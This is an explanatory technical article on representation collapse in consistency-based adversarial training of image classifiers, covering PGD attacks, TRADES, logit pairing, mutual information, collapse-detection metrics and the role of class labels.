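# Representation collapse in consistency-based adversarial training and the use of mutual information to prevent it

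## What is consistency-based adversarial training?

Consistency-based adversarial training is a family of methods for making neural networks robust to small, malicious changes in their input. These methods train a network to produce the same output, or the same internal representation, for an input and for a copy that an attacker has altered within a set limit. A network that ignores its input does this perfectly, so the training can reward the loss of all useful information, a failure researchers call representation collapse. One proposed remedy adds a term to the training objective based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, though the same kind of training now exists for language models.

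### Networks and adversarial examples

An image classification network has two parts, an encoder and a classifier. The encoder, which makes up most of the network, turns the pixels x into a vector called the representation, Z. The classifier, usually a single linear layer, multiplies Z by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class, which gives one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

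An adversarial example is an input altered within a set limit to change a model's output as much as possible. In the best-known case, reproduced in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a network classified a picture of a panda as a gibbon after a change too slight to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, produced it by shifting every pixel value by 0.007 on the network's scale, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

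A smaller example from the same paper shows where the weakness comes from. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a dataset of greyscale images with 784 pixels each. The model erred on 1.6% of clean images. They then shifted each pixel by 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1), up or down according to the sign of the model's weight for that pixel, and the error rate rose to 99%. Each shift changes the model's score only slightly, but the effects add up because they all go in the same direction. If the weights have average size m, the score moves by 0.25 × 784 × m = 196m, while a person can still read the digit.

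The definition includes a limit on the change. Work on images mostly uses a box constraint, which means no pixel value may change by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Below, S is the set of allowed perturbations δ.

For a linear model the worst perturbation follows directly from the weights. A deep network needs a search, and the usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of their training method. Each step computes

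xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

Here f is the network, y the correct label, and L the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. The gradient ∇ₓL shows which direction raises the loss for each pixel, and the sign function keeps only that direction. α sets the step size, and Π clips the result back into the box. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used ten steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, where a pixel with the value 100 may range from 92 to 108. If its gradient stays positive, the pixel moves through 102, 104 and 106 to 108, and clipping holds it there for the other six steps.

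PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is decent evidence that a gradient-based search would not find much worse perturbations, though isolated ones may exist. Because PGD can miss these, accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on true robustness.

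### Adversarial training with labels

Standard adversarial training runs this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem over the network's weights θ:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(f(x + δ), y) ],  with δ in S

E is the average over labelled examples. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. In practice, the training program runs PGD against the current weights for each batch of images, then takes one gradient step on the altered images. If the loss is small for every allowed δ, no allowed attack can succeed.

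Most of the benefit of adversarial training comes from searching for the worst-case perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST using a one-step attack, which needs less computation than a multi-step one, and cut its error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or above. The gains are smaller on harder images. On CIFAR-10, the network trained by Mądry's group classifies about 87% of clean images correctly and 46% of attacked ones.

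### Replacing the label with the model's own output

The label appears in both halves of the min-max problem. A consistency loss removes it and compares the network with itself:

R(f) = E[ max_δ D( f(x), f(x + δ) ) ],  with δ in S

D is some measure of distance. R(f) is the largest change in output that an allowed perturbation can cause, averaged over inputs. Minimizing R(f) does not require f(x) to be correct or to differ between images, and a constant f makes it zero.

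At δ = 0 the distance is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and PGD cannot move away from the clean image. Methods therefore add a small random displacement before the first step.

Matching can apply at the output probabilities, at the logits or at the internal representation. TRADES, the most widely used method of the family, matches probabilities. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it by splitting the error under attack into two parts: the inputs that the model gets wrong anyway, and those that it gets right but that lie so near a decision boundary that an allowed perturbation can carry them across. Each part has its own term in the loss:

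min_θ E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_δ L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Many implementations, including Su and colleagues', use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for the second term. Su and colleagues write β in place of 1/λ. For probability vectors p and q, the divergence is KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero only when p = q.

The weight 1/λ controls how strongly training penalizes inconsistency. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. They also built a toy problem whose inputs lie on a line divided into intervals of alternating class, each as wide as the perturbation limit. In this problem, the solution approaches a classifier that gives every input the same label as the weight grows without bound.

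Virtual adversarial training is two years older and had a different purpose: better accuracy on clean images when few of them have labels. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, defined the penalty at an input x as

KL( p(y|x; θ̂) ‖ p(y|x + r; θ) )

where r is the perturbation, of Euclidean length at most ε, that makes the divergence largest. The symbol θ̂ denotes the current weights treated as fixed, so the training step moves only the output for the perturbed input (a stop-gradient). The model's present answer thus serves as a "virtual" label. The full objective is the usual loss on labelled images plus α times the average penalty over all images, labelled or not. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 the method reached a test error of 14.9%, against 18.6% for the same penalty with random directions in place of the worst one.

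Adversarial logit pairing moves the comparison back one stage, to the scores before the softmax. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added to the labelled adversarial loss a term

λ · (1/m) Σᵢ L₂( f(xᵢ), f(x̃ᵢ) )

where x̃ᵢ is the adversarial copy of image xᵢ, m is the batch size, f now gives logits and L₂ is a squared-difference penalty. Their reasoning was that labels only tie x and x̃ to the same class, and carry no information that x̃ resembles x more than it resembles another member of that class. They reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted attack on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, where adversarial training without the term gave 3.9%.

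Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network trained with adversarial logit pairing and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found some real benefit, but much less than originally claimed. They also examined a variant in which Kannan and colleagues had paired the logits of random, unrelated images and, to their surprise, measured high robustness. This penalty pulled unrelated images together and looked like a defence only because it made the attacker's gradient search harder.

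The third place is inside the encoder. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, start from a loss with three terms:

α · L(f(x′), y) + β · L(f(x), y) + γ · Dist(z, z′)

Here x′ is the adversarial copy, z and z′ are the two representations, and Dist is cosine distance, which depends on the angle between z and z′. In the paper's experiments, matching representations reduced the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy more than matching logits did.

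Requiring representations to match is stricter than requiring logits to match, which is stricter than requiring probabilities to match. Equal representations give equal logits, and equal logits give equal probabilities. The converse doesn't hold in either case, because the final layer can map different representations to the same logits, and adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the same reason, if the representations collapse, so do the logits and probabilities, but the probabilities can be constant even when the encoder's representations still carry information about the input.

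### Why a loss without labels is attractive

Labelling images is expensive because it requires paid annotators, whereas unlabelled images can be gathered cheaply from the web. Robust training adds to the expense because it seems to need more data than ordinary training. An earlier theoretical result showed that, for two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, one labelled example is enough to classify clean points well, but robust classification needs a number of examples that grows roughly as √d. Building on this result, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) proved in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that one labelled example and on the order of √d unlabelled ones are enough for robust classification.

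Their argument for real images rests on a bound much like the one behind TRADES. The error under attack is at most the clean error plus a smoothness term, which is the chance that a perturbation changes the model's prediction. The smoothness term doesn't depend on labels, and it is also the larger term. For the network with 87% clean and 46% robust accuracy, 13 points of error come from misclassifying clean images and 41 from predictions that change under attack.

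Uesato and colleagues tried two kinds of target for the unlabelled images. Online targets are the model's own current outputs, as in virtual adversarial training. Fixed targets are labels predicted beforehand by a separate classifier trained on the few labelled images. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, their method reached 54.1% accuracy under a 20-step attack. Supervised training on the same labels gave 32.5%, and training with every available label gave 55.5%. Online targets alone gave a smaller gain of 12.9 points over the supervised baselines. All of these runs kept a labelled term in the loss, so they show that consistency can greatly improve robustness when labels are few, but they don't test whether it works without any labels.

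### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain or varied a random quantity is. The entropy of a quantity Y with probabilities pᵢ is H(Y) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A fair coin has entropy log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.325 nats, and a coin with two heads has 0.

Conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known. Mutual information is the difference:

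I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Suppose half the images in a dataset show cats and half show dogs. Let X be an image and Y a label sampled from the network's predicted probabilities. A network that assigns 0.9 to the correct animal for every image has H(Y|X) = 0.325 nats. Averaged over the dataset, each label has probability 0.5, so H(Y) = 0.693 and the mutual information is 0.368. A network that assigns 0.9 to "cat" for every image has the same conditional entropy, but its H(Y) is also 0.325, so the mutual information is zero.

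Both entropies matter. Miyato and colleagues improved their results on CIFAR-10 by adding H(Y|X) to the loss, which pushes the network towards confident predictions. This term alone does not prevent collapse, because a network that predicts "cat" with full confidence for every image also has H(Y|X) = 0. Other methods raise the mutual information as a whole. *Deep Clustering with a Constraint for Topological Invariance based on Symmetric InfoNCE* (Zhang, Wada and colleagues, 2023) describes one of them, IMSAT, as maximising the mutual information between image and cluster label while keeping the model locally smooth. The same definition applies to the representation Z, as I(X;Z).

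### Collapse and neural collapse

Collapse is complete when the model gives every input the same representation or output. It is partial when the model loses only some distinctions between inputs, as when classes merge or representations occupy only a few of the available dimensions.

Both forms occur in practice, and Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) produced them deliberately in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*. They trained networks without labels to match two randomly altered copies of each CIFAR-10 image, using ordinary image augmentations and no attacker, then tested how well a linear classifier could predict the class from the resulting representations. With only the matching loss, the 128 output dimensions stopped varying, the loss fell to 0.00 and the classifier scored 35%. When they forced each dimension to vary, the dimensions became near copies of one another,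 with an average correlation of 0.99, and the classifier scored 71%. A version that also forced the dimensions to be uncorrelated scored 84%, with the highest loss of the three. The partial form can still occur when training also pushes different images apart. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) reports that a network trained this way on ImageNet left some of its 128 output dimensions unused.

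Neural collapse differs from complete collapse because it removes the variation within each class but keeps the classes fully distinguishable. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, introduced the name for a pattern that appears when training with labels continues long after the training error has reached zero. The representations of each class gather around their class mean, while the class means move as far apart as possible, at equal distances and angles. With ten classes, the angle between any two means, measured from their common centre, is about 96 degrees. If the ten classes are equally common, the mutual information between representation and class is log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, compared with zero under complete collapse. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, treat the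 pattern as the theoretical optimum of supervised classification, which standard training rarely reaches in full.

Neural collapse is also compatible with robustness. Su and colleagues found it in networks after standard adversarial training. The class means had the same arrangement for clean and attacked images, though with more spread around each mean than in ordinary networks. The pattern was much weaker under TRADES, which adds the consistency term, even though those networks fitted the training data equally well.

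## Why can a constant output minimise a consistency loss?

A constant output gives the consistency loss R(f) its lowest possible value. R(f) averages, over inputs, the largest distance D(f(x), f(x + δ)) that a perturbation δ from the allowed set S can cause. Distances are never negative, so R(f) cannot fall below zero. If f gives the same vector c for every input, then f(x) = f(x + δ) = c for all x and δ. Every distance is therefore D(c, c) = 0, so R(f) = 0.

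The proof uses no property of S. Raising ε from 8/255 to 80/255, running PGD for a thousand steps instead of ten, or letting the attacker substitute a different image makes no difference, because no perturbation changes a constant output. The gradient with respect to the pixels is zero everywhere, so PGD stays at its random starting point. An ordinary network produces a constant output when the weights of its last layer are all zero, because only the biases remain.

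*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives f(x) ≡ 1 as an example of a model that is robust but useless. *MUSCLE* (Xie, Hussein and colleagues, 2020), which presents a method for training with few labels, makes the same point about consistency losses. A model that outputs [1, 0, …, 0] for every image minimises such a loss but is useless.

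Functions other than the constant can also minimise the loss. R(f) is zero whenever f doesn't change within the allowed box around each input. Two boxes don't overlap if the images at their centres differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel value. If this holds for every pair of images from different classes, a function can be constant inside each box and still separate the classes. A perfectly robust classifier then has zero loss, the same as a constant output.

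### KL divergence and cross-entropy

The proof needs D(c, c) = 0. Squared distance and KL divergence satisfy this for every c, so under either of them any constant will do. Cross-entropy, another common way to compare two probability vectors, behaves differently:

CE(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

When the output is constant, p = q = c, so the KL term is zero and the loss equals the entropy H(c). With ten classes, the loss is log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats for a uniform output and 0.54 nats for an output with 0.9 on one class and the rest spread evenly. It reaches zero only when the constant output is fully confident. A softmax can only approach this, because probabilities of exactly zero would need infinite logits.

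The consistency term in TRADES can be either a KL divergence or a cross-entropy. The KL divergence is zero for any constant output. Cross-entropy also favours confident outputs, as *Simplifying DINO via Coding Rate Regularization* (2025) points out. This gives less confident constants a higher loss, but it doesn't prevent collapse, because a constant output can also be confident.

Even that preference can disappear in training. DINO is a label-free method in which a "student" network learns to match a "teacher" built from the student's past weights. To prevent collapse, it uses centring, which stops one output from dominating, and sharpening, which makes the teacher's outputs more confident. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced DINO, reports that without centring, the entropy of the teacher's output went to 0, the confident constant. Without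 sharpening, it went to log K, the uniform constant over K outputs, even though DINO trains with cross-entropy and this constant has a high loss. This happens because DINO treats the teacher's output as fixed during each step, so its entropy, H(p), contributes no gradient. *Panda* (2025), which applies similar training to particle-physics data, notes that the gradient vanishes at both constants.

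### Reaching the constant and leaving it

Gradient descent may not find a collapsed optimum even when one exists, but Hua and colleagues' networks did collapse when trained with the matching loss alone. The DINO experiments compared four teachers. A constant output was a possible solution with each, but accuracy on ImageNet depended heavily on which teacher was used. With a copy of the current student as teacher, accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance level for a thousand classes. A teacher one training step old did no better. A teacher from the previous epoch (one full pass through the data) gave 66.6%, and a slow-moving average of past students gave 72.8%.

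Whether a network can leave the constant depends on the gradient there. For the squared distance between an input x and its adversarial copy x′, the gradient with respect to the network's weights θ is

∇_θ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² = 2 (J(x) − J(x′))ᵀ (f(x) − f(x′))

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. When the output is constant, the last factor in the gradient is zero, so the gradient is zero.

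A zero gradient could also mark a peak or a saddle, from which a small nudge would be enough to escape, so the neighbourhood matters too. Let the last layer compute f(x) = Wz + b, where z is the encoder's representation, and start from a W close to zero. If the encoder and the attack stay fixed, one training step of size η changes W to

W (I − 2ηC),  with C = E[ (z − z′)(z − z′)ᵀ ]

The matrix C measures how far the attack moves the representation in each direction. A small enough step shrinks W by a fixed proportion in each direction the attack affects and leaves it unchanged in the others. Since such a step never makes W grow, the consistency loss alone cannot move a network away from a constant output once it is near one.

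Escape needs another force. A labelled loss can supply one, since its gradient at the constant is usually not zero. The design of the network can supply one as well. De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, studied networks that use an extra layer, the predictor, to predict one representation from another, with a slowly updated copy of the encoder providing the target. In a linear version, a small difference between representations changes over time like e^(gt), where g solves

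g² + (r + σ)g + rσ(1 − μ) = 0

Here r is the speed at which the target network updates, σ is the strength of the force that shrinks differences, and μ is the ratio of the force that enlarges them to σ. With r = σ = 1 and μ = 2, one solution is g ≈ 0.41, so differences grow by about half per unit of time. With μ = 0.5, the solutions are −0.29 and −1.71, so differences die out. The boundary lies at μ = 1, and results from more than 800 training configurations on tabular data matched this boundary. A constant output has zero loss whatever the value of μ, but the network stays at that output only when μ is below 1.

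### Shrinking, merging and losing dimensions

A network can lower its consistency loss without collapsing completely, most easily by shrinking its representations. Multiplying every representation by 0.1 divides every squared distance by 100, which cuts the loss by 99%. If the classifier's weights grow tenfold to compensate, the logits do not change, so every attack that worked before still works and robustness does not change.

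A loss that matches probabilities can also be reduced without making the network more robust. Suppose a two-class network gives the logits (2, 0) for a clean image, and an attack turns them into (0, 2). The KL divergence between the two outputs is 1.52 nats. Dividing all logits by ten reduces the divergence to 0.02, though the attack still flips the predicted class.

Shrinking the outputs can also undo a safeguard against collapse. Hua and colleagues prevented complete collapse by normalising each output dimension to a fixed variance. When they gave the normalising layer a trainable scale, as is usual, the network could make the variance small again, and the accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 71% to 10%, the level of guessing.

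Cosine distance ignores length, so rescaling does not lower it, but adding the same vector to every representation does. The vectors [1, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0] are at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1. Adding [0, 0, 10] to both reduces the distance to about 0.01. The classifier can cancel the shared part with its added constants, so this too leaves the predictions unchanged. Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues (2022) reached a related conclusion for representations normalised to a fixed length in *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?*. When the last layer has an added constant, the simplest way to satisfy the length requirement is to set W to zero and use that constant alone as the output.

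Merging classes gives an attacker fewer ways to change a prediction, but it also lowers accuracy. If a network relabels every "dog" prediction as "cat", any attack that changes an image's new prediction would also have changed its original one. Merging therefore never raises the share of predictions that an attack can change. Suppose an attack can change the prediction for 40% of the images in a balanced ten-class dataset, and for half of those it can only switch the prediction between cat and dog. Merging the two classes cuts the share to 20%. However, the network now gets every dog wrong, so its clean accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

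Each time a classifier merges two classes, it removes the boundaries between them, and only a constant classifier has no boundaries. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that any non-constant classifier on real-valued features has points where an arbitrarily small change alters the prediction. Those points may lie far from any real image, so useful robust classifiers can still exist. But when classes lie close together, as in the alternating intervals of the TRADES toy problem, a heavy weight on consistency favours merging them.

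A network can also reduce the consistency loss by dropping the directions in which its representation is most sensitive. Suppose an attack can move the first coordinate of a two-dimensional representation by 1 and the second by 0.1. Deleting the first coordinate lowers the worst-case squared distance from 1.01 to 0.01. Whether the deletion does harm depends on what the coordinate encoded, which the consistency loss does not measure.

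Ziyin and colleagues worked out when this happens for a linear encoder whose loss also pushes different inputs apart. For one family of such losses, direction i disappears when

k·cᵢ + γ ≥ aᵢ

where aᵢ is the variance of the data along that direction, cᵢ is the variance that the random perturbations add, k is a constant that depends on the loss, and γ is the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. They then built inputs with two features, of which only the first determined the value to predict. When the perturbations affected only the irrelevant feature, losing it lowered the prediction error. When they affected both equally, collapse raised the error.

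Their perturbations were random noise, whereas an adversary picks the direction that moves the representation most. That direction may be relevant to the class.

### Why consistency scores mislead

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes three similar-sounding measures used in robustness research: the share of clean inputs that a model classifies correctly, the share of perturbed inputs that it classifies correctly, and the share of inputs whose prediction stays the same under perturbation, which is the only one of the three that measures consistency.

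A classifier that answers "cat" for every image has 100% consistency, because an attack never changes its answer. On a test set with ten equally common classes, it is right only on the cats, so its clean and robust accuracy are both 10%.

The network from Mądry's group has about 87% clean and 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its consistency is at least 46%, and at most 59% if every image it misclassifies without an attack keeps its wrong label under attack. The constant classifier's consistency is 100%, more than 40 points higher, although it classifies far fewer attacked images correctly. Its gap between clean and robust accuracy is also smaller, at zero compared with 41 points for the trained network.

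Some researchers accept this result as part of the definition of robustness. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) postulates that a constant classifier is maximally robust, because robustness and accuracy are separate goals. This position is coherent, but such a robustness score is only informative alongside an accuracy score. The same issue arises with language models. Africa and Mani (2026) warn in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that a model can be consistently wrong.

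Robust accuracy exposes the constant classifier here because the classes are balanced. If 70% of the images were cats, a classifier that always answered "cat" would score 70% on both clean and attacked images. Per-class accuracy would still reveal the problem, because it would be 100% for cats and 0% for every other class.

### How to detect collapse

The training loss cannot reveal collapse because it is also low when training succeeds. Researchers instead measure the representations and outputs directly, usually in several ways. *SADL* (2026), a study of representation collapse, explains that they use several measures because training seldom produces an exactly constant representation. More often, a few directions dominate, the overall scale almost vanishes, or the representation becomes less useful for prediction.

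**Variance per dimension** is the simplest check. It measures how much each coordinate of Z varies across a batch of inputs. A constant output gives zero variance in every coordinate, but harmless rescaling can also bring the variance close to zero. Representations shrunk to a thousandth of their size have a millionth of their former variance and carry the same information. Dividing by the average length of the vectors corrects for this. The check also misses redundancy. When Hua and colleagues' output dimensions became near copies of one another, each still had a standard deviation of 1.00.

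Measures based on distances between representations can share this weakness. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking the Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning* that adding any number of dimensions that are zero for every input does not change a popular score for how evenly representations spread over a sphere.

**Effective rank** estimates how many dimensions the representations really use. Ordinary rank is little help, because most matrices of representations have full rank in the strict sense, as *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (2023) notes. De Melo Costa and colleagues use the formula

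ERank(Z) = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ),  with pᵢ = sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ

where the sᵢ are the singular values of the matrix of representations, which measure its extent along perpendicular directions. If k of them are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix instead, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values once the data are centred. The choice changes the result. Singular values of 10 and 1 give an effective rank of 1.36, while their squares give 1.06, so numbers from different papers may not be comparable.

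Effective rank ignores scale, as *LDReg* (2024) points out. A constant plus a little independent noise in 128 dimensions can have an effective rank of nearly 128 after centring, although it carries almost no information about the input. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* therefore also tracks the average cosine similarity between representations, which approaches 1 when they all point the same way. A low effective rank need not be a failure. Under perfect neural collapse with ten balanced classes, the centred representations have an effective rank of 9 however many dimensions are available, and they identify the class perfectly.

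To test whether a network uses all its classes, we can average its predicted probabilities over many inputs and take the entropy of the average. A network that always answers "cat" with full confidence scores 0. One that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 for every image scores log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, the same as a perfect classifier on balanced data. The mutual information between input and predicted label is 0 for this uniform output and 2.30 nats for a perfect, fully confident classifier. But it can also be high for a network that confidently sorts images into ten groups unrelated to the true classes.

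The average entropy of individual predictions cannot reliably reveal collapse on its own either. Nilsson, Lapin and colleagues (2026), in *dIon*, monitored it while training a DINO-style network on mass spectra, which are measurements of molecular fragments. In one early run, the student and teacher converged to a single output distribution for all inputs, but the entropy stayed moderate throughout. The collapse was visible in the variance of the output probabilities across inputs, which fell to nearly zero together with the divergence between student and teacher. Consistency-based adversarial training aims for a small divergence, so of those two signals only the drop in variance would be a warning.

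The accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the representation comes closest to measuring how useful the representation is. Researchers freeze the encoder, train the classifier on the encoder's representations of labelled images, and test it on new images. With ten balanced classes, a constant representation gives 10% accuracy, which is chance level.

The result depends on which layer supplies the classifier's input. The linear classifier that still scored 35% on Hua and colleagues' collapsed network took its input from a layer before a small block called the projector. Once the projector's output had become constant, almost no gradient flowed back to the earlier layers, and they kept some information about the image.

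A linear classifier's accuracy also measures only how well the representation separates the labelled classes. Under neural collapse, the classifier can score 100% on the ten training classes even though the network represents every dog identically. And because the test images are normally clean, a network with a high score can still have a robust accuracy of zero.

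## Do class labels prevent collapse?

When training uses class labels, a constant output leads to a high classification loss, because a model that gives every image the same answer gets most of them wrong. Whether this loss is high enough to prevent collapse depends on how heavily the objective weights consistency and on how much the attacker may change the input.

### What a constant output costs

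Suppose training minimises L + wR, where L is the classification loss, R the consistency loss and w its weight. A constant output makes R zero. If it assigns probability cᵢ to class i, which makes up a share πᵢ of the data, the cross-entropy loss L is −Σ πᵢ log cᵢ. This is lowest when every cᵢ equals πᵢ, and it then equals H(Y), the entropy of the labels. With ten equally common classes, the best constant output therefore has a loss of log 10 ≈ 2.303 nats.

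Take an invented model with a classification loss of 0.6 and a consistency loss of 0.2. Its objective is 0.6 + 0.2w, while the constant scores 2.303 at any weight. The useful model wins as long as

w < (2.303 − 0.6) / 0.2 ≈ 8.5

The model scores 1.8 at w = 6 and 2.6 at w = 10, where it does worse than the constant. Unbalanced classes lower this threshold. With two classes split 90 to 10, the best constant has a loss of only 0.325 nats, so a model with L = 0.2 and R = 0.2 does worse than the constant once w exceeds about 0.6.

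Beating one model doesn't make the constant the best of all models. A perfectly robust classifier also has R = 0, so its lower classification loss beats the constant at every weight. Even where no such classifier exists, a model can multiply all its logits by a small factor s. For balanced classes and a KL consistency loss, the objective is then roughly

2.303 − a·s + w·b·s²

where a measures how far the correct class's logit exceeds the average logit, and b how much the attack can change the logits. If a is positive, some small s always gives a value below 2.303. The best choice is s = a/(2wb), so doubling the weight halves the logits. With a = b = 1 and w = 10, s is 0.05 and the gain over the constant is 0.025 nats.

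Under a KL loss, a large weight pushes the output probabilities towards the constant, but no finite weight makes the constant exactly optimal. The slope at s = 0 is −a whatever the weight, so the labelled loss pushes a network away from the constant. Accuracy can also stay high when the objective is close to 2.303, because shrinking the logits doesn't change which of them is largest. If the distance instead grows in proportion to s, as the unsquared Euclidean distance does, the constant achieves a lower objective than every rescaled copy of the model once w exceeds a/b.

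### Strong attacks and small networks

Adversarial training with labels can produce a constant classifier even without a consistency term. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues proved this for linear models in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020), showing that setting all weights to zero minimises the adversarial loss once the perturbation limit ε is large enough.

The two-class case shows why. Let the score be v·x, with label y = +1 or −1. The worst perturbation lowers the correct class's margin by ε‖v‖₁, where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the loss is

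log(1 + exp(−y v·x + ε‖v‖₁))

A small move away from v = 0 changes the average loss by about half of ε‖v‖₁ − E[y v·x]. For balanced classes, E[y xⱼ] is half the difference between the two class averages at pixel j. If ε is at least half the largest such difference, v = 0 minimizes the loss, because this change is never negative and the loss is convex. An attacker with such an ε can shift both class averages to their midpoint. For ε = 8/255, the condition holds if the class averages differ by at most 16/255 at every pixel.

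Deep networks can use features other than pixel averages, and their loss isn't convex, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Still, Liu and colleagues found in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that a larger ε made it harder for networks to leave the region where training starts. Some runs ended with a constant classifier. To address this, they began with a small ε and raised it during training.

Network size also matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on labelled PGD examples, the networks predicted one fixed class for every image. They concluded that robust classification requires a much larger network than ordinary classification.

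### Matching representations when every image has a label

Waseda and colleagues combined class labels with a strong penalty on differences between clean and adversarial representations. Their three-term loss, which they call naive, gives the cosine distance between these representations, z and z′, a weight of 30 for ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. The attack maximises the classification loss without using the distance term.

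They split the pull of the distance term into two halves. In terms of gradients,

∇Dist(z′, z) = ∇Dist(z′, sg(z)) + ∇Dist(sg(z′), z)

where sg is the stop-gradient, which treats its argument as fixed. The first half moves the adversarial representation towards the clean one, and Waseda and colleagues call this purification. The second half moves the clean representation towards the adversarial one. They call it corruption, because z′ contains the distortion that the attack introduced.

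A single linear layer, z = Wᵀx, makes the difference concrete. The attack shifts its output by Wᵀδ. If the distance is squared Euclidean, the gradients with respect to W are

purification: 2(x + δ)(Wᵀδ)ᵀ
corruption: −2x(Wᵀδ)ᵀ

and their sum is 2δ(Wᵀδ)ᵀ. A training step on the sum only weakens the layer's response to δ. Purification alone has an extra term in x, which moves the clean representation in the opposite direction to the attack's shift. As the attack usually pushes an image towards a wrong class, this term tends to drive the classes apart. The corruption half cancels it.

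Two losses are in gradient conflict when the dot product of their gradients is negative, so a step that lowers one tends to raise the other. With the naive loss, Waseda and colleagues found conflict between classification and matching in over 40% of the parameters. They also found that the share stayed around 50% across batch sizes, so noise from small batches doesn't explain the conflict. Training on the corruption half alone produced strong conflict, while training on the purification half alone reduced it.

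Applying the stop-gradient to z and keeping only purification did not by itself help ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The last column shows the average cosine similarity between the two losses' gradients.

| Stop-gradient | Separate batch normalisation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Gradient similarity |
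|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 82.93% | 46.50% | 0.06 |
| Yes | No | 82.47% | 45.21% | 0.68 |
| No | Yes | 84.35% | 47.96% | 0.14 |
| Yes | Yes | 85.51% | 49.30% | 0.59 |

The stop-gradient removed most of the conflict, but both accuracies fell slightly. It helped only when combined with separate batch normalisation. Batch normalisation layers rescale a network's internal values using their mean and variance over a batch. Clean and adversarial images have different statistics, so a layer that processes both learns mixed statistics that suit neither. The stop-gradient makes this worse because, without the corruption half, nothing pulls z towards z′, and the two drift further apart. Waseda and colleagues therefore gave the clean images their own normalisation layers during training and used only the adversarial images' layers at test time.

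These layers hold less than 0.1% of the parameters but have a large effect on accuracy. In the finished method, switching to the layers for clean images at test time raised clean accuracy from 87.9% to 92.8% but cut accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 52.1% to 2.0%.

The pattern varies somewhat between settings. On WideResNet-34-10, a larger network, the stop-gradient alone raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.2% to 42.0%, while separate normalisation alone raised it to 47.3%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, adding the stop-gradient to separate normalisation raised clean accuracy by about five points on both networks but barely changed robust accuracy.

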